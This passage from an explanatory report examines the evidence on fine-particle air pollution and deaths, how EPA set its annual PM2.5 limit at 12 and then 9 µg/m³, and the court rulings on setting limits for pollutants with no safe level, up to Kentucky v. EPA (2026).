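Pun and colleagues (2017) found that something unmeasured was probably affecting the link between fine particles and deaths in the Medicare data. Fine particles declined across the whole country, but faster in some places than in others. If nothing else were affecting the results, the national decline and the local departures from it should give the same risk per microgram. Deaths followed the national decline, but for every cause except chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, they showed almost no relation to the local departures. Pun and colleagues told EPA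 that they had expected this because they had not adjusted for smoking, income or other pollutants, and that the error could have raised or lowered the estimated risk. Their finding is still among the best evidence the critics have, because it comes from the same population as the largest cohort studies.

### Volunteers and animals in the laboratory

In a controlled human exposure study, researchers choose what each person breathes, so smoking habits and income cannot explain the result. Volunteers typically breathe fine particles for about two hours, often particles drawn from outdoor air and concentrated by a machine. Researchers then measure changes in the heart, blood and arteries. One common test measures how much an artery in the upper arm widens when blood flow increases. Weaker widening is a sign that the blood vessels are not working properly.

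This impairment is the most consistent finding, and EPA reports it after two-hour exposures at 149 µg/m³ and above. Other heart and circulatory effects often appear at about 120 µg/m³ and above. They include small rises in blood pressure, disturbed heart rhythm and changes in the blood that could promote clots, though not every study finds them.

Results at lower concentrations are mixed. Five hours of exposure to 24 µg/m³ affected some measures but not others, and 24 hours at 10.5 µg/m³ had no significant effect. Wyatt and colleagues (2020) exposed 21 healthy people aged 18 to 35 to 37.8 µg/m³ for four hours, during which they exercised intermittently, and found signs of inflammation and changes in the heart's electrical activity. But people breathe more air when they exercise, and EPA considers the dose roughly equal to that from two hours at 75 to 100 µg/m³.

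Such concentrations are rare outdoors. At monitors that met the standards in force before 2024, most two-hour readings were below 10 µg/m³ and almost none exceeded 30. The total dose in the laboratory is less extreme than the concentration. At the same breathing rate, a person inhales about the same mass of particles in two hours at 120 µg/m³ as in 27 hours at 9 µg/m³. But a volunteer receives the whole dose in one short session, while residents keep inhaling particles for decades.

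Harm might rise in a straight line from zero, or it might begin at 20 µg/m³ and rise more steeply, and either curve could produce the same effect at 120. Testing people at 12 µg/m³ would not easily settle which is right. If harm is proportional to concentration, the effect at 12 is a tenth as large as at 120. The number of volunteers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a study that needed 20 people at 120 would need about 2,000 at 12. A small study that finds no effect at 12 µg/m³ therefore isn't evidence of a threshold. The volunteers are also mostly healthy adults, so a level that affected none of them might still harm someone with heart disease.

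It is also unclear how much a temporary change in an artery matters. Two bodies of lung specialists, the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society, treat lasting impairment of the blood vessels as a marker of harm but are less certain about temporary changes.

Researchers can expose animals for longer than people and look for more serious disease. Mice bred to develop atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty plaque in the arteries, developed more of it after breathing concentrated particles for four to six months. In other experiments, exposed animals had weaker heart contractions and higher blood pressure. Together with the human results, these findings support a plausible pathway from the lungs to the heart, in which particles inflame the lungs and disturb the nerves that regulate the heart, and the blood vessels then deteriorate.

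Most long-term animal studies used concentrations between 66 and more than 400 µg/m³. Two used much lower concentrations and found impaired lung development at 16.8 µg/m³ and a greater potential for cancer at 17.7 µg/m³. Both are still above the old limit of 12 µg/m³, and nobody knows exactly how to convert a dose that harms a mouse into one that harms a person.

### The dispute over causation, 2018 to 2020

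EPA's scientists concluded in 2019 that fine particles cause deaths and cardiovascular disease. Several members of CASAC, the agency's advisory committee, thought this conclusion relied too heavily on associations. In their 2019 advice, the members who wanted to keep the limit at 12 µg/m³ wrote that such data "should not be interpreted more strongly than warranted". The committee's chair, Tony Cox, pressed for studies that used formal methods of causal inference.

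Bachmann (2019), who had spent 33 years in EPA's air office and had a lead role in its particle reviews up to 2006, objected that the chair was asking for studies that nobody had properly vetted or that did not yet exist. He thought the chair was putting these ahead of a large body of epidemiology and its supporting evidence.

EPA's administrator sided with the members who wanted no change. EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020) kept the limit at 12 µg/m³ because of "important uncertainties" about harm below it, which was a narrower reason than a general doubt about causation. In the accountability studies the administrator considered, concentrations started at 13.2 µg/m³ or higher, and the laboratory exposures were well above what people breathe in areas that meet the standard. He concluded that nobody had shown a benefit from cleaning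 air that already met the limit.

This was a reasonable description of the accountability studies he had, but it was soon out of date. The scientific assessment behind his decision generally covered work published up to January 2018, and the three studies with lower starting points came out between 2018 and 2020. EPA included them when it began reconsidering the decision in 2021.

Those who think fine particles cause the harm reply that the designs have different weaknesses, so no single mistake could account for all the results. An unrecorded difference in smoking could bias the results of a cohort study, but it would not make deaths fall in the counties that had to clean up their air unless smoking also fell faster there. Neither problem could explain why a volunteer's artery responds poorly after two hours of breathing particles. Each kind of study would need its own error, and all the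 errors would have to bias the results in the same direction.

The argument is strong, though the designs are less independent than it implies. Many of the studies use Medicare records, and several policies reduced other pollutants along with the particles. Laboratory studies help separate the effects of particles from those of gases, because the machines that concentrate particles do not concentrate the gases around them. The free-market Cato Institute's *Rethinking Air Quality Regulation* (2025) still describes the causal link as an unanswered question. Critics can fairly dispute the number of deaths, but they would have to disregard both the experiments and the epidemiology to deny any causal effect.

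### The concentrations each kind of evidence covers

The evidence that fine particles cause harm is strongest at concentrations above those that now matter most for setting the limit. Human experiments find consistent effects only above about 120 µg/m³, and the lowest concentration at which animal experiments find effects is near 17. The accountability studies extend down to average concentrations of about 7 to 10. Below that, the evidence comes almost entirely from cohort studies, whose curves are unreliable there because of gaps in the data and errors in estimating exposure. EPA considers the relation between fine particles and long-term mortality roughly linear above 8 µg/m³, but accepts that below 8 the curve could be straight, steeper or flatter.

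Studies of life expectancy add to the doubt that the curve is steeper in cleaner air. Pope and colleagues (2009) compared 51 American metropolitan areas from the 1970s to the early 2000s and found that life expectancy rose 0.61 years for each 10 µg/m³ drop in fine particles. In an extension to 2000–2007, when the air was cleaner, the gain was 0.35 years for the same drop. Other things changed between the two periods, so the comparison doesn't settle the shape of the curve, but it runs against the Medicare estimates in which each microgram matters more below 12 µg/m³.

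There is therefore good reason to expect fewer deaths if a county's fine-particle level falls from 10.5 µg/m³ to 9, though how many fewer is uncertain. A forecast for a further cut from 8 to 7 would depend mostly on the shape that researchers assume for the curve relating particle concentration to deaths.

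## How EPA turned the studies into 12 and then 9 µg/m³

The concentration-response curve has no known safe point that EPA could adopt as a limit, so the agency needs another way to choose one. In 2012 and 2024, it found the lowest mean concentration among the main American studies that reported harm and set the limit somewhat below it, at 12 µg/m³ in 2012 and 9 in 2024. In 2020, the EPA Administrator applied a different method to much of the same evidence and kept the limit at 12.

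### The steps before the decision

EPA staff begin with a science assessment, which reviews the research and grades the evidence that fine particles cause each kind of harm. The two highest grades are "causal" and "likely to be causal", and administrators give most weight to harms with these grades. In 2019 staff graded the evidence "causal" for deaths and for heart and circulatory disease, and "likely to be causal" for respiratory disease, cancer and damage to the nervous system.

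When EPA reopened the 2020 decision in June 2021, its staff wrote a supplement to the existing assessment rather than repeating all of it. The supplement covered research published up to about March 2021 and was limited to the subjects most likely to affect the decision. It included American and Canadian studies of deaths and heart disease, accountability studies, and studies that used newer methods to deal with confounding.

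Staff then write a policy assessment, which considers what limits the evidence could support. They pick out "key" studies, mostly large ones covering many cities or states, whose pollution data span the same years as their health data. They also estimate how many deaths fine particles would cause under each possible limit. For the 2024 decision, they modeled 47 urban areas with nearly 60 million people aged 30 to 99, adjusting each area's 2015 pollution until it just met the standards then in force. Using results from large cohort studies, EPA attributed up to 45,100 deaths in that year to long-term exposure at the adjusted levels. Many places had cleaner air than the standards required, so the figure is an estimate of deaths if each area had just met the standards, not of actual deaths.

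In 30 of the areas, air that met the annual standard would also meet the 24-hour standard, so the annual standard was the binding one. For these areas, EPA estimated that a limit of 11 µg/m³ would cut the deaths attributed to particles by 7 to 9 per cent compared with a limit of 12. The cut would be 15 to 19 per cent at a limit of 10, 22 to 28 per cent at 9, and 30 to 37 per cent at 8. Each further microgram brings a similar gain, so no particular level stands out. The estimates also assume that the link between particles and deaths in the cohort studies is causal. The CASAC members who doubted those studies in 2019 saw little use in the estimates.

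CASAC reviews drafts of both assessments. By law its seven members include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. The Administrator then publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. In January 2023 EPA proposed a limit between 9 and 10. EPA's *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2024), a set of briefing slides, reports nearly 700,000 comments. Many industry groups wanted to keep 12, while many health and environmental groups wanted 8.

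The Administrator makes the final choice. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), which upheld the limit of 9, that he must explain any important departure from CASAC's advice. The limit may be no stricter than needed to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Administrator may not consider the cost of meeting it.

### The lowest study mean

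Most of a study's data lie around the study mean, and EPA wrote in 2012 that the evidence is "strongest at and around the long-term average". A study with a mean of 11 µg/m³ is good evidence of harm at about 11 µg/m³ and much weaker evidence of harm at 6 µg/m³.

EPA therefore lists the key American studies that found harm, identifies the lowest study mean among them, and sets the limit somewhat below it. No formula determines how far below. EPA says it worked in broadly this way in its 1997, 2006 and 2012 reviews, setting limits near or a little below the study means.

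In the 2012 review, the lowest mean concentration among the main American studies was about 12.9 µg/m³. The limit then was 15, so researchers had found harm where the average concentration was well below it. CASAC had supported a new limit between 11 and 13, and EPA chose 12.

By 2024 researchers had studied cleaner air. EPA found that mean fine-particle levels in the key American studies that used only monitors ranged from 9.9 to 16.5 µg/m³. In those that combined monitors with satellite data and computer models, and took account of where people live, the means ranged from 9.3 to 12.2. Michael Regan, then the EPA Administrator, set the limit at 9.0, just below the lowest of these means.

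EPA set the limit about 7 per cent below the lowest study mean in 2012 and about 3 per cent below it in 2024. A 7 per cent gap in 2024 would have put the limit at about 8.6 µg/m³. The choice of studies matters as much. The lowest mean in 2024, 9.3, came from a single study that EPA had not considered in 2020, and the next lowest was 9.8. Without that study, the same method would more naturally have led to a limit of about 9.5.

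The result also depends on how researchers calculate the mean. Suppose a region is divided into ten equal squares. One square is a city, where 900,000 people breathe air with 10 µg/m³ of fine particles. The other nine are countryside, where a total of 100,000 people breathe air with 6 µg/m³. Averaging across squares gives (10 + 9 × 6) ÷ 10 = 6.4 µg/m³. Averaging across people gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 µg/m³ for the same air, residents and deaths.

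Some American studies averaged particle levels over land and reported means as low as 8.1 µg/m³. EPA did not base the limit on them because such an average may differ greatly from what the people in the study breathed. If EPA had treated 8.1 like the other means, the limit would have been below 8 µg/m³.

Regan checked 9.0 against other figures, to which he gave less weight. In two large studies, one of them the Medicare study by Di and colleagues, a quarter of the exposure estimates were below 9.1 µg/m³. Two analyses restricted to exposures below 12 had a mean of 9.6. The lowest starting concentration in the accountability studies was 10.0. A limit of 9.0 is below all of these, but the 9.1 and the 9.6 are not independent, since Di and colleagues' data contributed to both.

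### The average of the study means

Andrew Wheeler, the Administrator in 2020, considered the studies together instead of looking for the lowest mean. He averaged the means of the key American studies that used monitors and got 13.5 µg/m³. This was above the limit of 12, so he judged that the studies did not show that the limit was too weak.

Suppose four studies find harm, with means of 16, 14, 12 and 10 µg/m³. The average of the means is 13 and the lowest is 10. If a fifth study then finds harm at a mean of 15, the lowest mean stays at 10 but the average rises to 13.4. Under the averaging method, this extra evidence of harm would make any given limit look more protective and so support a weaker one, even though it doesn't undermine the finding at 10.

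Wheeler had other reasons for keeping 12. As EPA later recounted, he gave less weight to studies that estimated exposure with the newer models because he thought the approach was too uncertain. He also noted that an area's highest design value tends to be 10 to 20 per cent above the average of all its monitors. On that basis, a study mean of 13.5 corresponds to a design value of about 14.9 to 16.2, well above 12. He also doubted that the epidemiology could identify a particular harmful concentration.

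Someone with those doubts has some reason to look at the studies as a group, because the study with the lowest mean may be an outlier. But the average of the means mostly reflects how many studies researchers did when the air was dirtier, not where the evidence becomes weak. According to EPA, the lowest means in the studies assessed by 2019 were 9.9 µg/m³ for those using monitors and 10.7 for those using models. The 2012 method would therefore have led to a limit below 12 in 2020 as well.

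Regan rejected the averaging method because he judged that it would not protect health with an adequate margin of safety. He also had evidence that Wheeler lacked, including the newer accountability studies and more studies designed to deal with confounding. EPA called it "pure speculation" to guess what Wheeler would have decided with the same record. The two men differed in judgment as well as in the evidence they had, because Wheeler could have used the older method and chose not to.

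### Design values and average exposure

A study mean is an average exposure, but a county passes or fails on its highest monitor. EPA compared the two and found that the highest design value in an urban area is typically 15 to 18 per cent above the average exposure that the newer models estimate for its residents.

An area whose residents breathe 9.3 µg/m³ on average would therefore have a design value of about 10.7 to 11.0 µg/m³ (9.3 × 1.15 to 9.3 × 1.18). Industry groups argued that this justified a limit of 10. The arithmetic supports them for the average resident, because if an area's highest monitor reads 10, its average resident breathes about 8.5 to 8.7 µg/m³, which is below the lowest study mean. EPA staff had concluded that a limit up to 15 to 18 per cent above a study mean would generally keep exposure below that mean.

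Health groups objected that some people live near the highest monitor, and that a lower average across the city does not protect them. CASAC's majority agreed, noting that the reading at that monitor "reflects actual exposure levels". With a limit of 10 µg/m³, these residents could still breathe air above 9.3, where the evidence of harm is strong.

Regan sided with the health groups on the result. A limit of 9.0 keeps even the highest monitor below 9.3, and the average resident of an area that just meets it would breathe about 7.6 to 7.8 µg/m³. He counted this additional reduction towards the margin of safety. A study mean of 9.3 therefore supports a limit of 10 if EPA aims to protect the average resident, but 9 if it aims to protect the most exposed neighbourhood. Epidemiology cannot determine which aim EPA should choose, though the Act's emphasis on sensitive groups and a margin of safety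 favours the stricter one.

### What CASAC advised

CASAC's advice changed between the two decisions. In 2019 its members disagreed, and most wanted to keep 12. EPA re-established the committee with new members in 2021, and in 2022 all of them agreed that 12 was too high. New membership probably explains part of the change, but so does new evidence. One member who took part in both reviews favoured keeping 12 in the first and a limit between 10 and 11 in the second.

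The majority in 2022 recommended a limit between 8 and 10 µg/m³. They cited American and Canadian studies that found higher death rates even where the mean concentration was below 10. They also thought EPA was wrong to focus on the means, because the larger studies have plenty of data below them. No study had identified a threshold, and EPA's analysis suggested that a lower limit would narrow the gap in exposure between racial groups.

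The minority recommended 10 to 11 µg/m³. They pointed out that few key studies had found significant harm at means below 9.6, and that design values are usually higher than average exposures. They also thought other pollutants and confounders made it difficult to justify anything lower. Ten was the only level within both ranges. Regan chose 9, which was in the middle of the majority's range and below the minority's.

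The majority also wanted to cut the 24-hour limit from 35 µg/m³ to between 25 and 30, but Regan kept it at 35, partly because EPA expected a lower annual limit to reduce the daily peaks as well.

### How the World Health Organization got to 5

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a much lower annual level, 5 µg/m³, in its 2021 air quality guidelines. Its experts looked for the lowest exposure at which they could still be confident of harm. For each study of long-term exposure and deaths, they found the 5th percentile of exposure, which only one participant in twenty fell below, instead of using the mean.

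The five lowest of these values were 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 4.8 and 6.7 µg/m³. Their average is 4.2, and WHO set its guideline slightly above that, at 5. Four of the five studies were Canadian, so the guideline is based mainly on data from people who live in some of the cleanest air researchers have studied.

WHO's guideline has no legal force. Governments may treat it as a long-term goal, and WHO offers interim targets of 35, 25, 15 and 10 µg/m³ for places far from meeting it. Because governments that miss the guideline don't have to write a clean-up plan, WHO can rely on less certain evidence than a regulator whose limit must be no stricter than necessary.

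The table compares these methods, and adds what would have happened if EPA had applied its own method to Canadian studies.

| Method | Input (µg/m³) | Result (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat below the lowest American study mean, 2012 | About 12.9 | 12 |
| Average of American study means, 2020 | 13.5 | 12 kept |
| Somewhat below the lowest American study mean, 2024 | 9.3 | 9 |
| Lowest American study mean converted to a design value | 9.3 × 1.15 to 1.18 | 10.7 to 11.0; industry argued for 10 |
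| CASAC majority, 2022 | Study means below 10, and data below the means | 8 to 10 |
| CASAC minority, 2022 | Few significant findings at means below 9.6; higher design values; confounding | 10 to 11 |
| Somewhat below the lowest Canadian study mean (not used) | 5.9 | Below 5.9 |
| Average of the five lowest 5th percentiles, WHO 2021 | 4.2 | 5 |

### Why EPA stopped at 9

Several studies reported harm in air well below 9 µg/m³. In the key Canadian studies that used models, mean concentrations ranged from 5.9 to 9.8 µg/m³. In one American study of short-term exposure, a quarter of the deaths occurred at concentrations below 6.7 µg/m³. EPA accepted these studies as further evidence that particles are harmful, but did not use them to set the limit.

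EPA objected to the Canadian means because they come from a different pattern of settlement. The contiguous United States has nearly ten times as many people per square kilometre as Canada, and the newer Canadian studies include large rural areas, where monitors are sparse and the models less reliable. The Canadian studies in the 2012 review had concentrated on cities, and their means were similar to the American ones. EPA set aside the figure of 6.7 because it describes the concentrations at which people died, whereas the 9.1 in the other two studies describes the exposures of all participants.

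These are reasonable grounds for caution, but if EPA had applied its usual method to the Canadian studies, the limit would have been below 6 µg/m³ rather than 9. Rural monitoring is sparse in the United States too, and the American studies EPA relied on also used models to fill the gaps.

EPA stopped at 9 mainly because it was less confident where data were thin. Regan gave some weight to the 25th percentile, the level below which a quarter of the exposures fall, because the newer studies are large enough to include many deaths there. He gave no weight to the 10th percentile in choosing the number. EPA was also unsure of the curve's shape below 8 µg/m³, so it could not say how much a further cut would achieve.

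Regan reached the same conclusion from the risk estimates. With a limit of 10 µg/m³, some people would still breathe air above the lowest study means. With a limit of 9, EPA estimated that everyone's exposure would be below 9 and most people's below 8. With a limit of 8, most exposures would be below 7, and he was much less confident that the predicted benefits would occur.

On this argument, confidence declines as the limit falls, but it does not drop sharply at 9. By the same ratio of 15 to 18 per cent, cutting the limit from 10 to 9 lowers the average resident's exposure from about 8.6 µg/m³ to 7.7, and cutting it from 9 to 8 lowers exposure from about 7.7 to 6.9. Part of the first cut's benefit and all of the second's therefore fall in the uncertain range below 8.

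Health groups could also argue that the uncertainty calls for a larger margin of safety. EPA had acknowledged in 2020 that the margin should prevent pollution that may pose an unacceptable risk, even if nobody can identify the risk precisely. Regan answered that 9 µg/m³ already included a margin because it was below the range where the evidence was strongest. He judged that anything lower would be stricter than necessary.

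He could stop there because the Act does not require a zero-risk limit. For a pollutant with no known threshold, such a limit would mean removing every particle that people produce, and even that would not bring the concentration to zero. EPA estimates the background level, from natural sources and other countries, at roughly 0.5 to 3 µg/m³. The Administrator has to decide which risks are unacceptable, and the courts review whether he has explained the decision reasonably.

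However, EPA did not say how many deaths would be acceptable. It estimated that, in the 30 areas, particles would still cause about three-quarters as many deaths at a limit of 9 as at a limit of 12. Regan justified the limit by how confident he was in the evidence at each concentration.

### A limit that follows the studies

As the air gets cleaner, people in newer studies have breathed less pollution, so the study means fall. If those studies still find harm, the lowest-mean method calls for a lower limit. Once areas have met that limit, the next generation of studies will have lower means again.

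If every area just met the limit of 9 µg/m³, average exposure would be about 7.7, and a study of people in those areas might well find harm. If EPA then set the limit 3 per cent below that average, the gap it used in 2024, the new limit would be about 7.5. Once every area just met 7.5, average exposure would be about 6.4 and the next limit about 6.2. The limit could keep falling even if the true curve relating exposure to harm never changed and researchers had estimated it correctly at the start.

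Critics can fairly say that such a limit depends on where people lived when researchers studied them, not on how dangerous a given concentration is. This can make a limit too weak. If nobody had studied Americans in cleaner air after 2012, the lowest mean would have stayed at about 12.9 µg/m³, and the method would still have supported a limit of 12, no matter how harmful 10 was.

EPA answers that a lower study mean is new knowledge. Before there were large studies of people breathing about 10 µg/m³, harm at that level could only be extrapolated from more polluted places, and the effect might have leveled off at lower concentrations. Later studies could have found no effect, but most found one. The mean marks where the evidence is strongest, and EPA stresses that it is not a "bright line" between safe and unsafe air. The Act requires EPA to revisit its limits as the science develops.

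The answer is sound but incomplete. The fall from 12 to 9 µg/m³ depended on studies finding harm in cleaner air, and future studies may not. The Canadian team, for example, found no overall association with deaths among people exposed to less than 10 µg/m³. As exposures converge on a narrow range of low values, a real effect will also become harder to detect, so the method could stop lowering the limit while the particles are still causing harm.

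EPA can also stop lowering the limit sooner by deciding that the evidence below a certain level is too uncertain, as Regan did in 2024. But larger studies could resolve the uncertainty he cited below 8 µg/m³. If they show that deaths keep falling in a straight line as pollution drops to 5, EPA will lose its main reason for stopping at 9. It will then have to defend the limit by saying how much risk the public should accept, which it has not had to do so far because it has used the lowest-mean method.

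## What the courts require of a limit when no level is safe

The courts require EPA to explain its choice of fine-particle limits and forbid it to weigh cost when setting them. They have not required it to say how many deaths may still occur under those limits, or to use a formula that produces a single number.

### The words of the Act and the 1978 lead limit

Under the Clean Air Act, the Administrator must set each primary standard at the level he judges "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". He must base the standard on a review of the latest science. Congress did not define "requisite" or "adequate", and this provision does not mention cost.

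The D.C. Circuit, which hears all challenges to national air standards, interpreted these words in *Lead Industries Association v. EPA* (1980). Two years earlier, EPA had set a limit of 1.5 µg/m³ for lead in air. It started from the highest blood lead level it considered safe for a young child, 30 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL). To keep 99.5 per cent of children below that level, the average had to be about 15 µg/dL. Food, water and other sources accounted for about 12, which left 3 for air. Each µg/m³ of lead in air added about 2 µg/dL to a child's blood, so the limit was 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 µg/m³.

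Lead companies argued that EPA should have considered whether industry could afford to comply, and that it had guarded against effects nobody had shown to be clearly harmful. The court rejected both arguments. Congress had told EPA which factors to consider, and cost and feasibility were not among them. A margin of safety would be of little use if EPA had to wait until the harm was certain. The court let the Administrator decide how to provide the margin, and he had done it by making cautious assumptions while calculating the limit instead of lowering the result at the end.

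The lead calculation worked because EPA believed it had a safe blood level to start from. Researchers later found harm at much lower blood levels, and in 2008 EPA cut the air limit to 0.15 µg/m³. EPA had no such starting point for fine particles, even in 1997.

### The 1999 ruling that EPA had no principle

Businesses and several states sued over two limits that EPA set in 1997, its first PM2.5 standard and a new ozone limit of 0.08 parts per million. In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999), two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel held that EPA's interpretation of the Act made the Act unconstitutional. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law, but it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court had not used the doctrine to strike down a statute since 1935.

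The two judges accepted that EPA had considered sensible factors, such as the severity of the effects and the number of people affected, but found that it had no rule for turning those factors into a number. If a pollutant does harm at every level above zero, any limit other than zero permits some harm, and EPA has to say how much is too much. EPA had preferred 0.08 to 0.07 for ozone because the effects at 0.07 were less certain and less serious. The same reason would have supported choosing 0.09 over 0.08, since effects become less certain and less serious at each lower level. EPA's reason for tightening a limit, that harm was possible below the old one, could equally justify a limit of zero. In the judges' view, EPA's reasoning let it choose any concentration between zero and just below that of the London smog of 1952, which killed thousands of people.

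EPA had also pointed out that its scientific advisers opposed an ozone limit below 0.08. The judges gave this little weight because the advisers had not explained why. The judges sent the rules back so that EPA could find a principle of its own, and suggested a common unit of harm that would combine the number of people affected with the severity and probability of the effects. EPA could not instead choose a stopping point by weighing benefits against costs, because *Lead Industries* had ruled that out.

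The objection applies equally to the present limit. Regan stopped at 9 µg/m³ because he was less confident in the benefits of going lower, but someone who had stopped at 10 could have given the same reason.

### The Supreme Court's answer in 2001

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), all nine justices of the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's constitutional ruling. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, read "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary. EPA must therefore set a limit neither higher nor lower than necessary to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The Court had upheld vaguer instructions to other agencies, and it found this one well within constitutional bounds.

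Scalia accepted that pollutants without a threshold force EPA to make "judgments of degree", but he said that agencies make such judgments all the time and that Congress does not have to tell them exactly how much harm is too much. He also rejected the lower court's proposed remedy. If Congress had given EPA no guidance, EPA could not fix this by inventing a principle, because choosing the principle would mean using the power that Congress had wrongly delegated.

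The Court agreed with *Lead Industries* that EPA may not consider cost when it sets a standard. Congress had expressly allowed EPA to consider cost in other parts of the Act, and Scalia did not believe it would have hidden so important a factor in words like "requisite" and "adequate". States can consider cost later, when they decide which sources of pollution to control.

*Whitman* establishes that Congress may leave the number to EPA's judgment, but it gives no principle for choosing it. Scalia's definition, "sufficient, but not more than necessary", is easy to apply to a pollutant with a known threshold, since EPA can set the limit a little below it. For fine particles, someone must first decide how much protection is enough. EPA estimates that most of the deaths expected at a limit of 12 µg/m³ would still occur at 9. A limit of 9 is therefore sufficient only if public health is protected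 despite those deaths, and a limit of 8 is more than necessary only if protecting public health doesn't require preventing the additional deaths that 8 would avoid.

Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that EPA may not weigh cost, but wrote separately to explain why this need not lead to a limit of zero. He said the Act "does not require the EPA to eliminate every health risk, however slight". He thought the Administrator could consider how serious the effects were, how many people they would reach, how uncertain the estimates were, which risks people ordinarily tolerate, and whether a limit would itself damage health. A limit so strict that it destroyed industry would leave people poorer and sicker, and so would not be "requisite" to protect them.

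Breyer's reading gives EPA a sensible reason to set a limit above zero. It also comes close to letting the agency consider cost after all, because a rule that makes people poor enough to harm their health does so by being expensive. He wrote only for himself, so other judges need not follow his reading.

The case then returned to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld both limits in 2002. The court required EPA to give reasons, but not to identify a level below which the risk was negligible. It also let EPA consider how close each possible limit was to natural background levels when choosing between them.

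### EPA's request to strike down its own rule

EPA had told the court that it planned to write a rule to replace the limit of 9 µg/m³. In November 2025 it dropped that plan, changed sides in the litigation and asked the judges to cancel the existing rule. Writing a replacement would have required EPA to publish a proposal, answer public comments and defend a different number with evidence. Vargas describes the request to cancel the rule as part of a wider attempt by the administration to avoid that process. EPA made two arguments for cancelling it that did not depend on whether 9 µg/m³ was the right level. It said that it had lacked authority to issue the rule without a fuller scientific review, and that it should have considered cost.

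Three judges decided the case, *Kentucky v. EPA*, and Douglas Ginsburg wrote their unanimous opinion of 26 June 2026. *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock* (2026), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes him as a libertarian and no friend of regulation. He was also in the two-judge majority in 1999, but on the constitutional question he now had to follow *Whitman*.

The judges decided for themselves what the Act means. But on scientific questions they gave EPA "an extreme degree of deference", and asked only whether it had considered the relevant factors and reasonably explained its conclusions.

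The challengers' main legal argument was that an early revision of a standard requires the same "thorough review" as a scheduled one. EPA had revised the particle limit early after writing only a supplement to its 2019 science assessment. Since 1970 the Act has provided that a standard "may be revised in the same manner as promulgated". In 1977 Congress added a duty to complete a thorough review every five years and allowed EPA to act "earlier or more frequently".

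The D.C. Circuit disagreed, partly because the sentence on early action omits the word "thorough". Congress had added the five-year review requirement to keep the standards from falling behind the science, and the judges thought requiring a full review before every early change would defeat that purpose. EPA must still complete a full review every five years, and any early revision must meet the Act's health test and rest on adequate reasons.

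### Cost and attainability in the 2026 ruling

The business groups accepted that under *Whitman* EPA may ignore cost when it chooses the level, but they argued that it must consider cost when it decides whether to revise the standard at all. The Act calls for revisions "as may be appropriate", and in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a case about a different part of the Act, the Supreme Court had held that "appropriate" requires some attention to cost.

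The D.C. Circuit answered that the rest of the sentence ties "appropriate" to the provision on protecting public health. Scalia had written both Supreme Court opinions, and in the second he had explained why the first case was different. The judges also thought it made no practical difference at which stage EPA considered cost. If EPA could refuse to revise a weak limit because a stricter one would be expensive, cost would affect the limit.

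The courts treated attainability, meaning whether areas can meet the standard, the same way. EPA may consider it when enforcing a standard but not when setting one, because Congress knew that some places would struggle and allowed EPA to relax enforcement case by case instead of weakening the national limit. A county that cannot get below 9 µg/m³ because of wildfire smoke may have grounds for different treatment, but this would not justify raising the limit to 10.

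The states had also accused EPA of tightening the limit to promote environmental justice and fight climate change, neither of which the Act allows as a reason. The judges found nothing in the record to support the accusation.

### Why 9 was lawful, though other numbers might be too

The challengers did not point to an important study that EPA had overlooked. The D.C. Circuit had also several times approved setting a limit somewhat below the lowest study mean, including in a 2014 case about the limit of 12. It accepted Regan's explanation for departing from Wheeler's decision.

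The judges also rejected the business groups' argument for a limit of 10. They held that Regan was entitled to protect people who live where concentrations are highest, and that he had explained this choice.

But they denied that Regan's choice of 9 was "the only permissible judgment on this record", and noted that CASAC's members had recommended levels from 8 to 11. By this reasoning, they would probably also have upheld a well-explained limit of 10, and perhaps one of 8. No court has decided whether Wheeler acted lawfully when he kept the limit at 12. The case against his decision has been on hold for more than five years.

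### What the petitions ask the Supreme Court to change

In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups read the sentence on early action as shorthand for everything in the sentence before it. They point out that the early-action sentence also omits any power to revise existing standards. If every omission counted, EPA could never revise a standard early.

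The D.C. Circuit avoided this difficulty by finding the power to revise in the 1970 provision. Both groups of petitioners object that EPA had not relied on that provision for this purpose, and that a judge first suggested it at the hearing. A court must normally judge an agency's action by the agency's own reasons. The judges answered that this rule does not apply to questions about what a statute means, and that EPA had cited the provision anyway in its response to public comments.

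The Office of the Kentucky Attorney General argues on behalf of the states that the ruling lets a new Administrator quickly reverse the previous Administrator's decision on almost the same evidence. That is partly what happened, though Regan also had new studies, including the one that the choice of 9 micrograms per cubic meter largely depended on.

The petitioners say that *Whitman* covers only the choice of a level. States report together spending millions of dollars and thousands of staff hours just on recommending which areas meet the new limit. Even if the Supreme Court agreed with the petitioners, the effect might be only a delay, because EPA could decline to revise a standard early on grounds of expense but would again have to set the limit on health grounds alone at the next five-year review.

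In one sentence of their petition, the business groups go further and ask the Court to reconsider *Whitman* if it controls the case, including its ruling that the Act is constitutional. This would reopen the question the D.C. Circuit raised in 1999. The states come close to the same point when they warn that a future Administrator who believed no amount of fine particles was safe could set the limit at zero, whatever the consequences. They argue that considering cost would provide the missing restraint.

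Under *Whitman*, a limit of zero would be unlawful if it were stricter than necessary. But nobody has defined how much protection is necessary, so a court would struggle to say where an Administrator had gone too far. Even so, the outcome the states fear is unlikely. EPA has never set a fine-particle limit near the background level, and an Administrator who tried would have to explain rejecting the advice of every CASAC member, none of whom recommended a limit below 8 µg/m³ in 2022.

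Legal Planet said in June that the Court might well decline to hear the case because the D.C. Circuit's opinion was so clear. Wheeler has since filed his own brief, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The business groups say they cannot simply wait for EPA to write a new rule. If EPA relaxes a standard, areas that had failed to meet it may have to keep controls at least as strict as before.

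### Whether a duty to give reasons is enough

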